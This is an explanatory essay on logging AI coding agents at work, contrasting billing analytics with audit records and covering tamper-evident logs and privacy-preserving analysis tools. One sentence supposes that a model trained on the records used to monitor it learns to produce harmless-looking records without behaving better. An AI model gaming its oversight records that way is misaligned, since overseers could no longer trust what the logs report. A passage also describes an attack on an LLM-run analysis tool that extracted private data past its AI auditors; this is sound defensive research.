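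Supporters of reuse can fairly reply that measurement often improves what it measures. Truck drivers kept to their hours more often, and some of the organisations in the survey kept better records. If a company requires a person's answer before any customer data is deleted, checking and enforcing that rule will probably produce more answers, but the company can't assume they will be careful. Gains in measured work and losses elsewhere could explain why research found no overall effect of monitoring on performance, though there are other possible explanations.

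A company that already ranks engineers on approvals could check whether the ranking has corrupted the log by comparing response times and the number of approved actions that later had to be reversed in the months before and after the ranking began. If response times fell and reversals rose, while the agent and the kind of work stayed much the same, the ranking would be the likely cause. The company would need to count reversals from its repair and incident records, because the approval log alone would show only that people had become faster.

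## Does commercial demand improve the records or narrow them?

Employers who use a log to rate people can change how those people work. Commercial demand can also change what the log contains, because departments and customers who pay for it ask for the fields they need.

Suppose an engineer approves an agent's command that deletes a table of customer orders. To charge her team for the agent's work, the finance department needs her identity, the time, the number of tokens and the price. Usage analytics may also record whether the task succeeded. An investigator needs all of this, plus four facts that an accurate bill doesn't require: who authorised the deletion, under which policy, what data the agent touched and who can restore the table.

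### Two records of the same work

Anthropic's Cowork produces both usage totals and records of individual events. Its spend report adds up each person's use of each model over a chosen period. Companies can also export events as they happen, and Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* recommends using this export for security monitoring and for investigating incidents.

| Question | Spend report | Exported events |
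|---|---|---|
| Who used the agent? | Email address | Email address |
| What did it cost? | Requests, tokens, and cost before and after discounts | Tokens and estimated cost of each request |
| What did the agent do? | Not included | Each tool call and whether it succeeded; its details if switched on |
| Who allowed the action? | Not included | The user, or an existing permission |
| What data did it touch? | Not included | Connected folders; individual files if switched on |
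| Under which policy? | Not included | Only that an existing permission applied |
| Who can reverse it? | Not included | Not included |

The events are far better evidence, but if an action ran under an existing permission, the investigator still has to find out who granted it and what the company's rules were that day. Anthropic can't know who in a customer's company is allowed to restore a database, so the customer has to keep that information itself and connect it to the log.

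The evidence also depends on where an employee starts a session. A company can choose to capture content from Cowork sessions that begin in the desktop app, but according to Anthropic, sessions that begin on the web or on a phone export only metadata. Both kinds of session still produce a cost figure, so the finance department would have no reason to ask for the missing content.

Research on agent logging has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods commonly record an operation's inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer record the permissions that governed it. Logging software can measure directly how long a call takes, but someone has to design the software to attach the right permission to each action.

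They also found that logs track work less reliably when it passes from one agent to another. A finance department can add up the tokens of five agents without knowing which agent instructed the others. An investigator needs to know that, and may also need the messages between the agents. One study in the survey found that private data could leak through such messages even when the final output contained none. A company that discovers these gaps after an incident can't fill them because, as Wang and colleagues point out, later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that wasn't logged at the time.

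### What the builders of agents describe

Shi and DiFranzo's audit of 63 public documents suggests that agent records mainly serve the people who build agents. They reviewed 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks, all published since 2020. They chose documents detailed enough to show how an agent is controlled, rather than sampling at random.

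One researcher then judged how clearly each document described a series of functions, using fairly strict criteria. For example, a general statement that a human is "in the loop" counted only as a partial description of a checkpoint. A clear description had to place a pause or review before an action with real consequences.

| Function | Documents that describe it clearly | Documents that describe it partly |
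|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 |
| Record of the agent's steps | 37 | 23 |
| Limits on its authority | 17 | 38 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| Way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| Way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that these records serve debugging more than accountability. A developer who wants to reproduce a failure needs the sequence of tool calls. That sequence may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, which company policy allowed the message, whether it contained private data or who can retract it.

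They give the example of a coding agent whose every edit is on record. Colleagues can see exactly how a shared file changed, but perhaps not why the agent's task covered that file. Restoring the old version is easy, but it won't undo a message the agent sent or a public release that others have already copied.

A simple keyword search of the same documents showed a similar pattern. Terms for tools, records and execution had an average hit rate of 0.49, compared with 0.11 for terms such as checkpoint, rollback and appeal.

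The counts may exaggerate the gap, because there is little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper on a new technical method. The 17 other documents show the same pattern, but they are a small group. Nine have clear records and none has a clear way to undo an action. No second researcher checked the judgements. The audit also doesn't cover who paid for the records, so it can't show that commercial demand caused the gap. People who build agents may simply record what they need to fix them.

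### Why good budget data make poor evidence

Anthropic's customers can load usage figures into their own software through its Analytics API. Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* describes several limits:

- Figures on activity, such as messages sent or commits made, are daily totals and become available only after three days.
- Cost and token figures come by the minute, hour or day, but Anthropic can revise them for up to 30 days as late events arrive.
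- The figures leave out any use of Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

Events that reach the log late matter little for a budget. Suppose a company spends $40,000 on agents in a month and late events add another $200. The first total was 99.5% complete, which is good enough for deciding whether to raise a team's limit. But if an agent deleted the orders table, that command could be among the late events, and an investigator working from the first version of the log would miss it.

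Delay also affects the two uses differently. A finance department that closes its books monthly can wait 30 days for final figures, as Anthropic advises customers to do when they need totals accurate enough for invoicing. But a security team that suspects an attacker is directing an agent can't wait three days for a count of yesterday's sessions, and the count wouldn't identify the command even if it were final and available immediately.

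Anthropic directs customers to its Compliance API for audits, which provides individual actions and the content of conversations. It doesn't present the Analytics API, which provides usage figures, as an audit tool. A company would make a mistake only if it bought the usage figures and assumed they would also be enough for an inquiry.

Bedrock sessions are missing from compliance records as well as usage figures. When Anthropic extended the Compliance API to Claude Code, it left out sessions that run on Bedrock or on the equivalent services from Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. A company that uses Claude Code through Bedrock still gets a bill from Amazon, so its accounts are complete, but it can investigate an incident only if it has exported the events itself.

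### Cowork's audit records came later

Anthropic gave customers usage data on Cowork before it gave them full audit records. At first, Cowork's activity didn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API or data exports. *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* told customers who needed an audit trail for compliance not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Customers could already track usage, costs and tool activity through exported events, but Anthropic warned that these events did not replace an audit log.

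On 9 April 2026, Anthropic added Cowork to the Analytics API, according to Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes* (2026). Customers could then see how much each person used Cowork. Full transcripts of Cowork sessions became generally available through the Compliance API about four and a half months later, on 26 August, according to *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security software company Harmonic Security. Anthropic had already tested them with customers.

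This order fits the view that suppliers meet the demand for usage figures first. But the April release also helped oversight. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the exported events now recorded whether each action was approved manually or automatically.

Some customers also demanded audit records. Syracuse University kept Cowork switched off for everyone in its Claude organisation, and the university's *Claude Cowork* calls the lack of audit coverage the most critical concern. A supplier that wants such customers has a commercial reason to improve its oversight records. Anthropic described its later extension of audit coverage as closing a gap, but didn't attribute the change to any customer's refusal.

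Commercial demand comes from finance departments and managers, but also from customers, such as a bank or university, that won't buy an agent without an audit trail. These customers can improve the record for everyone on the same plan, though customers on cheaper plans may not benefit. Anthropic provides its usage dashboard, including the leaderboard, on both Team and Enterprise plans. But among its workplace plans, only Enterprise includes the Compliance API, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. A small company on a Team plan can rank its engineers, but it has to rely on events it has exported itself to investigate one of their agents.

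### Microsoft's paid security logs

An attack on Microsoft's email service shows what can happen when a supplier charges extra for a security record, though that record tracked access to mailboxes rather than the actions of AI agents.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and the accounts of more than 500 individuals, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government had set up the board, with members from government and industry, to examine major cyber incidents. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge proof that they were logged in as legitimate users. A flaw in Microsoft's software let the forgeries work on almost any account in its online email service.

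The US State Department noticed the intrusion first. It had bought a more expensive licence that included a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when a person or program opens items in a mailbox. Its security staff had learned which programs normally opened which mailboxes and written rules to flag anything unusual. On 16 June one of these rules, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft, which hadn't detected the intrusion. By then the hackers had been reading some mailboxes for weeks, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

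Victims without the licence couldn't review past activity in the same way. The Commerce Department learned of the attack when Microsoft notified it a week later. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, but couldn't supply the earlier entries because it had never collected them for this customer. It first gave 21 June as the date the hackers reached Commerce's data, but later provided records showing that they had been there since 6 June. The British victims didn't have the log either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

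Officials at the US cyber security agency CISA later imitated the attack on a test system and concluded that the hackers couldn't have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. If Microsoft had kept this log for every customer, every victim organisation would have had evidence of the intrusion, even if no one had noticed it at the time.

In its March 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that selling detailed security logs as an extra "should stop". It wanted cloud companies to log all access to a customer's business data, including access by their own staff, and to keep the logs for at least six months at no additional charge. The board said Microsoft had charged for such logging "until recently".

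Paying customers like the State Department gave Microsoft a reason to offer a detailed log, and the department used it to find an attack that Microsoft had missed. But most of the victims didn't have the log because of its price, and they couldn't buy records for the missing weeks afterwards.

Making the log free solves only part of the problem. The board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department had the log and three years' experience of spotting unusual mailbox access. It had bought the log for security, so the case doesn't show that demand for cost reports or staff rankings would produce equally useful evidence.

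Agent logs can have the same gap. Harmonic Security advises companies to switch on Anthropic's Compliance API before they introduce Cowork, because the API's activity feed doesn't cover events from before it was switched on. A company that waits until its first incident could end up in the Commerce Department's position.

### Reasons to keep less

Volume is one reason a company might not keep all its records, even after paying for good ones. At the rate Elastic recorded, about 240 events per user per day, a company with 1,000 engineers would collect about 88 million events a year. If each event took up one kilobyte, a year's log would take up about 88 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop. If each event also held 50 kilobytes of prompts, commands and output, the log would grow to about 4.5 terabytes. These event sizes are invented, but they show why a company that wants to save space would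 drop the content first, and it could still calculate every bill from what remained.

Privacy law pushes in the same direction, since companies can be fined for keeping personal data longer than they need it, and the prospect of a lawsuit can have the same effect. Anthropic lists eDiscovery, the search for electronic records in legal disputes, among the uses of the Compliance API. A transcript may protect a company by showing that an agent ignored its instructions, or harm it by showing that a manager ignored a warning. The company's lawyers can't know in advance which they will find, so they may prefer to delete everything early.

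Deleting logs early can prevent investigators from establishing when an intrusion began. Microsoft reported that the hackers first entered its customers' mailboxes on 15 May 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that they may have entered earlier, because Microsoft had relied on logs that it normally kept for 30 days. Microsoft also lacked the records to establish how or when the hackers stole the key.

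The board therefore wanted cloud companies to log all access to such keys, and to keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It suggested keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more. These periods are much longer than the six months to a year that the CNIL considers usual, but a record of who accessed a key reveals far less about people's ordinary work than a record of every command their agents ran.

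Budgeting rarely requires such old records. Anthropic lets customers query cost figures for the past 365 days, which is enough to track monthly changes in spending. An export of its audit log covers 180 days, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, and leaves out conversation content. A company that wants to investigate older incidents has to store copies elsewhere and pay for the storage without help from the finance department.

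Shi and DiFranzo suggest varying how long records are kept by the kind of action, and preserving the relevant records once a dispute begins. Records of routine test runs could be deleted after a few weeks, while those of an agent deleting customer data are kept longer. People affected by an agent's mistake need this extra time because they often weren't the ones using the agent. A customer whose order an agent deleted may notice only when it fails to arrive.

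### What an invoice can and can't check

Commercial demand improves the completeness and accuracy of records most when the recorded activity costs money. Anthropic states that its exported spend reports should closely match the customer's invoice, so the finance department can find errors by comparing the two. An engineer's refusals don't appear on any invoice. If an update stopped Claude Code from recording them, every bill would still be correct, and the error could go unnoticed until an investigator needed to know what the engineer had refused.

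Demand for cost figures gives a company little reason to protect its log from alteration. Finance staff want Anthropic to correct a wrong total, and usually don't mind if the new figure replaces the old one. An investigator needs to know what the log showed before the correction, who changed it and when. Recording those details takes work that a cost report doesn't require.

Commercial demand also doesn't make a log more representative. Hospital audit logs have been used commercially for years, but it is still uncommon to check the resulting figures against observed work, and rankings can lead people to change the work itself. AI developers have another commercial use for the records, which is training models. A model trained on the same records that people use to monitor it may learn to produce harmless-looking records without behaving any better.

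A company can still use its bills to check part of its oversight log. Anthropic's spend report includes the number of requests for each person and model, and Claude Code writes an event to the company's own log for each request. If Anthropic counted 5,000 requests for an engineer and the company's log has only 4,200, some events never arrived or someone removed them. The engineer can't edit Anthropic's count, so comparing the two would catch a deletion that Elastic's search for silent machines would miss. The comparison wouldn't detect missing approvals, because Anthropic doesn't bill for approvals.

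## Can oversight and analytics be kept apart?

A company can reserve an agent's full log for investigations and give everyone else, including the finance department, a reduced copy. Engineers then have less reason to fear that a manager will look up how quickly they approve the agent's requests. This separation works well for figures that cover hundreds of people but badly for small teams. It also depends on managers following rules that they could change.

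### A separated log, step by step

Suppose an engineer accepts an agent's command after four seconds. In a separated design, the company would handle this event in five steps:

1. The logging program immediately signs the event with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can forge one. It writes the event to a restricted store, where programs can add entries but nobody can overwrite them. The CNIL recommends similar storage for security logs.
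2. A second program makes a reduced copy for analytics. It keeps the type of action but drops the prompts, commands and file names, and it replaces the engineer's name and email address with a random code, or *pseudonym*.
3. Someone outside both the security team and the analytics team, such as the data protection officer, keeps the table that links pseudonyms to people.
4. Whenever anyone opens either store, the system records who looked, when, and what they searched for.
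5. To put a name to a pseudonym, or to search the full log for a named person, an employee must state a reason, such as an incident number, and a second person must agree.

An analyst might notice in the reduced copy that the person with pseudonym 4471 approved 40 deletions, each within a second. The analyst doesn't need the person's name to find out whether the approval screen is confusing. If one of those deletions destroyed customer orders, an investigator can cite the incident and ask for the name, but a department head who wants it for an appraisal has no incident to cite.

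Pseudonyms can sometimes be traced back to people. If the company computed each pseudonym from an email address with a known formula, anyone with the staff directory could apply it to every address and find the matches. Exact times can also identify people. A manager who remembers that an engineer fixed a fault at 23:42 on Tuesday could look up that minute, find her pseudonym and see everything else recorded under it. The reduced copy should therefore contain dates without times, and the company should issue new pseudonyms regularly. Changing pseudonyms makes it harder to notice that one person is becoming overloaded over a year, but it doesn't affect team totals, which don't need pseudonyms.

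### What chained hashes reveal

An administrator who runs the restricted store may still be able to replace the whole file with an edited version. A *hash chain* makes such a change visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

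In a chain, the logging program computes each event's hash from the event itself and the hash of the event before it. Suppose someone later changes the engineer's response time from 4 seconds to 40, to make her approval look more careful. (These hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

| Event | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks to delete a table | a91f | a91f |
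| Engineer accepts after 4 seconds, later changed to 40 | 3c07 | e5d2 |
| Deletion runs | 88be | 1f60 |

Editing the entry changes the second hash and, through it, every later one. If the editor leaves the old hashes in place, they no longer match the events. But an administrator could recompute all the later hashes, making the edited chain look consistent again.

To prevent this, the company can regularly give the latest hash to someone the administrator has no power over, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor holds 88be and the log now produces 1f60, someone has changed the third event or an earlier one. The auditor can check this without learning what any engineer did. The administrator can still rewrite events recorded since the last handover, so a daily handover protects more events than a monthly one.

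A hash chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. If Elastic's logging script crashes and Cursor runs a command anyway, the next recorded event follows the last one and every hash is correct. Wang and colleagues describe agent logs as the product of logging mechanisms built around the agent, so the chain omits whatever those mechanisms miss. To find missing events, a company needs a second record of the same activity, such as the vendor's count of requests.

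### How a group total exposes one person

Companies often try to protect individuals by reporting only on groups. Suppose a company's dashboard shows totals only for groups of at least five people. A team of six used 9.0 million tokens in October. Its manager then requests the total without one engineer, and the dashboard shows 7.4 million. Both groups meet the minimum size, but the difference, 1.6 million tokens, is what that engineer used.

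Even if the company stopped managers from choosing their own groups, they could still estimate one person's use when someone joins or leaves a team. If the engineer moves to another department and her five colleagues work much as before, the drop in the next month's total is a fair estimate of her use. Rounding totals to the nearest million helps only a little. The manager would see 9 million and then 7 million, and could still work out that she used between 1 and 3 million.

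A single team report can sometimes reveal individual members' refusal counts. If it shows that a team of six refused none of the agent's requests all month, the manager knows that each member refused none.

Hiding small groups has a similar weakness. Anthropic's research tool drops any result that covers too few users, but Anthropic concedes that readers can sometimes recover it by elimination. In its example, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration, so the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm in itself, because the reader still doesn't know whose conversation it was, but a manager reading a report on six engineers might well guess.

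### Adding noise to the totals

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published figure, usually by adding random error, or *noise*. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully.

A common choice is Laplace noise, which is as likely to be positive as negative and is more often small than large. Its typical size depends on a number called the scale:

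scale = sensitivity ÷ epsilon

*Sensitivity* is the most that one person can change the total. *Epsilon* sets how much the published figure may reveal, and a smaller epsilon means more noise. The company has to cap what each person contributes to the total, because otherwise one heavy user could change it by any amount. The scale of Laplace noise is the sensitivity divided by epsilon, so a cap of 2 million tokens and an epsilon of 1 give a scale of 2 million. The standard deviation is the scale times the square root of 2, or about 2.8 million tokens.

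An epsilon of 1 means that adding or removing one person's data can make any published total at most about 2.7 times as likely. Suppose the manager knows what the other five engineers used and thinks the sixth is equally likely to have used nothing or the full 2 million. After seeing one noisy total, he can be at most 73% sure of either.

Adding noise also makes the subtraction unreliable. The dashboard would add noise separately to the six-person and five-person totals, so the difference would have a standard deviation of 4 million tokens. The manager might calculate that the engineer used 5 million tokens or minus 2 million.

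But the noise makes the team's own total nearly useless. The most that one person can change a total is the same however many people it covers, so a small team's total gets as much noise as a large group's.

| People | True total | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 million | 2.8 million | 31% |
| 60 | 90 million | 2.8 million | 3% |
| 600 | 900 million | 2.8 million | 0.3% |

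For the team of six, the published figure would be off by more than half in about one month out of ten, too unreliable for anyone to set a budget with. For 600 people, the error would hardly matter.

Repeated reports weaken the protection. If the dashboard added fresh noise each time, a manager could load the same report a hundred times and average the results, which would shrink the noise to a tenth. The company should save the first answer and reuse it, and set a combined limit on epsilon for all its reports. Under the simplest method, twelve monthly totals that share an epsilon of 1 each get a twelfth of it. The standard deviation of the noise then rises to about 34 million tokens, which is nearly 4% of the total for 600 people and several times the total for six.

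The cap causes another problem for finance. An engineer who used 30 million tokens is counted as using 2 million, so finance can't use the noisy total to divide a bill or find a runaway agent and needs exact figures instead. If the manager can see those figures too, he can do the subtraction with them, and the noise on the dashboard no longer protects anyone.

A company that buys software with this feature also has to check what it does. NIST warns that a vendor may promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) can help a buyer judge such claims. A buyer of the invented dashboard would want to know the epsilon, the cap, and whether the limit covers one report or a whole year.

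### Clio, one tool for safety and research

Prompts and responses are harder to protect than token counts, because a sentence can identify someone in many ways. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude without having people read them. Anthropic uses it both to research how people use AI and to catch misuse, so it is a practical test of whether two uses of the same record can be kept apart. Most of the conversations come from members of the public, though Anthropic has also used the tool on its own staff.

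In a research study, Clio works as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private information.
2. The software groups similar answers into clusters, and discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. Another model reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and short summary, again without private information.
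4. A further model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
5. The software arranges the remaining clusters from broad to narrow, and analysts browse them.

An analyst might see a cluster about fixing faults in web applications, but not who asked or what they wrote. Tamkin and colleagues tested the protections on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of which contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Such information remained in about 1.5% of the answers after the first step and in none of the final cluster summaries. A model made these judgements, and it had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

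For safety work, Anthropic leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the cluster revealed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts after investigating them. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic doesn't automatically act against accounts based on clusters alone.

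Researchers and investigators therefore both use Clio on the same kind of data, and only settings and access rules keep the researchers from seeing accounts. Group-level research can't replace the investigators' access to individual accounts, because Clio finds patterns across many conversations and would miss a single case of extreme misuse. Similarly, a monthly team total wouldn't show the one command that deleted the orders table.

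### Its uses in 2025 and 2026

*Urania* (2025), which proposes an alternative to Clio, notes that one study used Clio on more than four million conversations to find out which economic tasks people did with Claude.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of its own employees, the closest example to workplace analytics. It ran its privacy-preserving tool on 200,000 of their Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. Between those months, human turns per transcript fell on average from 6.2 to 4.1, while the tasks became more complex. Anthropic also compared teams and found, for example, that its security team used Claude Code mostly to understand existing code. An employer can thus learn how its staff's work is changing without ranking anyone, though comparing named teams could still embarrass a small team.

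Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used grouped data to study how people oversee Claude Code. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. These group figures suggest that an engineer who approves fewer actions may have changed how she supervises the agent. A manager who saw only her falling number of approvals might conclude instead that she had stopped paying attention.

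This privacy makes errors harder to find, because Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the sessions and couldn't read the underlying data to check the results. A later study of expertise also used Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis, on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only clusters and totals. When their results revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, Anthropic passed the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, which deals with misuse, so information flowed from research back to oversight. An employer could have a similar rule that analysts report dangerous patterns of approvals to the security team. That would be easier to defend than letting managers take names from the security log.

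### Can someone get past Clio's protections?

Before releasing the results of these studies, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description echoed the project's own wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

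*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from attacking a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. The researchers assumed that the attacker could add conversations to the data and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When Claude models ran the copy, the attacker correctly named the target's disease in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from those facts alone. In a separate test, AI auditors like the one that checks Clio's summaries flagged none of 163 leaking summaries.

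The attack became much harder as the data grew. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack confidently extracted the disease in only 2% of cases when Claude models ran the copy. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain, partly because it samples conversations at random and publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

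An employer should take the stronger attacker seriously, because a manager knows far more about six engineers than a stranger knows about Claude's users. In some products, the manager can also choose the team and the dates.

Differential privacy protects summaries better. *Urania* presents a version of Clio that adds noise to the counts of keywords in each cluster and chooses keywords from the noisy counts (*SHIP*, 2026). In Annamalai and colleagues' tests with Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were always right against Clio but right only 48% of the time against Urania. The Urania result used an epsilon of 25, which gives far weaker protection than in the token example.

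Google already uses Urania to study people's requests for AI images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). That paper reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection, while Annamalai and colleagues point out that Urania covers fewer topics. Both findings can be true if Urania describes common topics well and drops rare ones. Its privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, so an engineer who starts hundreds of sessions a month gets weaker protection than someone who starts one.

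### Where the company needs an outside check

Totals for a small team can reveal what individuals did, and an outside auditor can't solve this problem. No total for six people can be both accurate enough for a budget and vague enough to hide each person's share. The company has to decide which figures are useful enough to justify that exposure. It might give managers a small team's exact token cost, since someone has to pay the bill, but report approval times and refusals only for the whole company.

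Administrators need an outside check because they can get around the rules without anyone noticing. Someone with access to both stores could match entries in the reduced copy to the full log without needing the table of names. Different people should run the two stores, but a small company may have only one administrator. Larger companies may not be ready either. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte report in which only 21% of the companies surveyed had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

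Even at Anthropic, the separation relies on controlling access. Anthropic promises users that its employees get no access to raw conversations through Clio's general research. But Clio processes those conversations in a secure environment that a few authorised staff can enter, as Tamkin and colleagues explain. Users can't check whether the access rules hold. In a company with an agent log, an auditor could test such rules by trying to look up an engineer without a valid reason, then checking whether the attempt appears in the access records. The company should also store those records where administrators can't edit them.

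Investigators need names, so the company can't avoid identifying people altogether. An investigator who looks into a deleted table may also learn that the engineer did little that afternoon. The investigator should leave that out of the report and shouldn't write the engineer's appraisal. A vague reason such as "security review" could cover almost any search, and a second approver who answers to the same director may agree to everything. Someone outside that chain of command should review the requests to search the logs. If one department had made 30 of the year's 40 requests and nobody had refused any, the reviewer would have good reason to ask why. The reviewer needs to see who made each request and the reason they gave, but rarely the engineers' log entries.

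**Changes to the rules** are the hardest problem, because the employer owns both stores. Its managers can lower the minimum group size or order the data protection officer to hand over the table of names. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that compares an agent's handling of data with its stated privacy policy, and engineers could run a similar tool on their own machines. But that tool monitors the agent, so it wouldn't detect a manager searching the company's store months later. Only someone with power over the employer can make it follow the rules, for example through a collective agreement that the employer can't change alone.

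Deleting data is the one kind of promise the company can make that later managers can't take back. If it destroys each month's table of names and full log after six months, nobody can use that month's approvals in an appraisal afterwards. But an investigator who discovers an old intrusion in the seventh month won't be able to find out who approved what.
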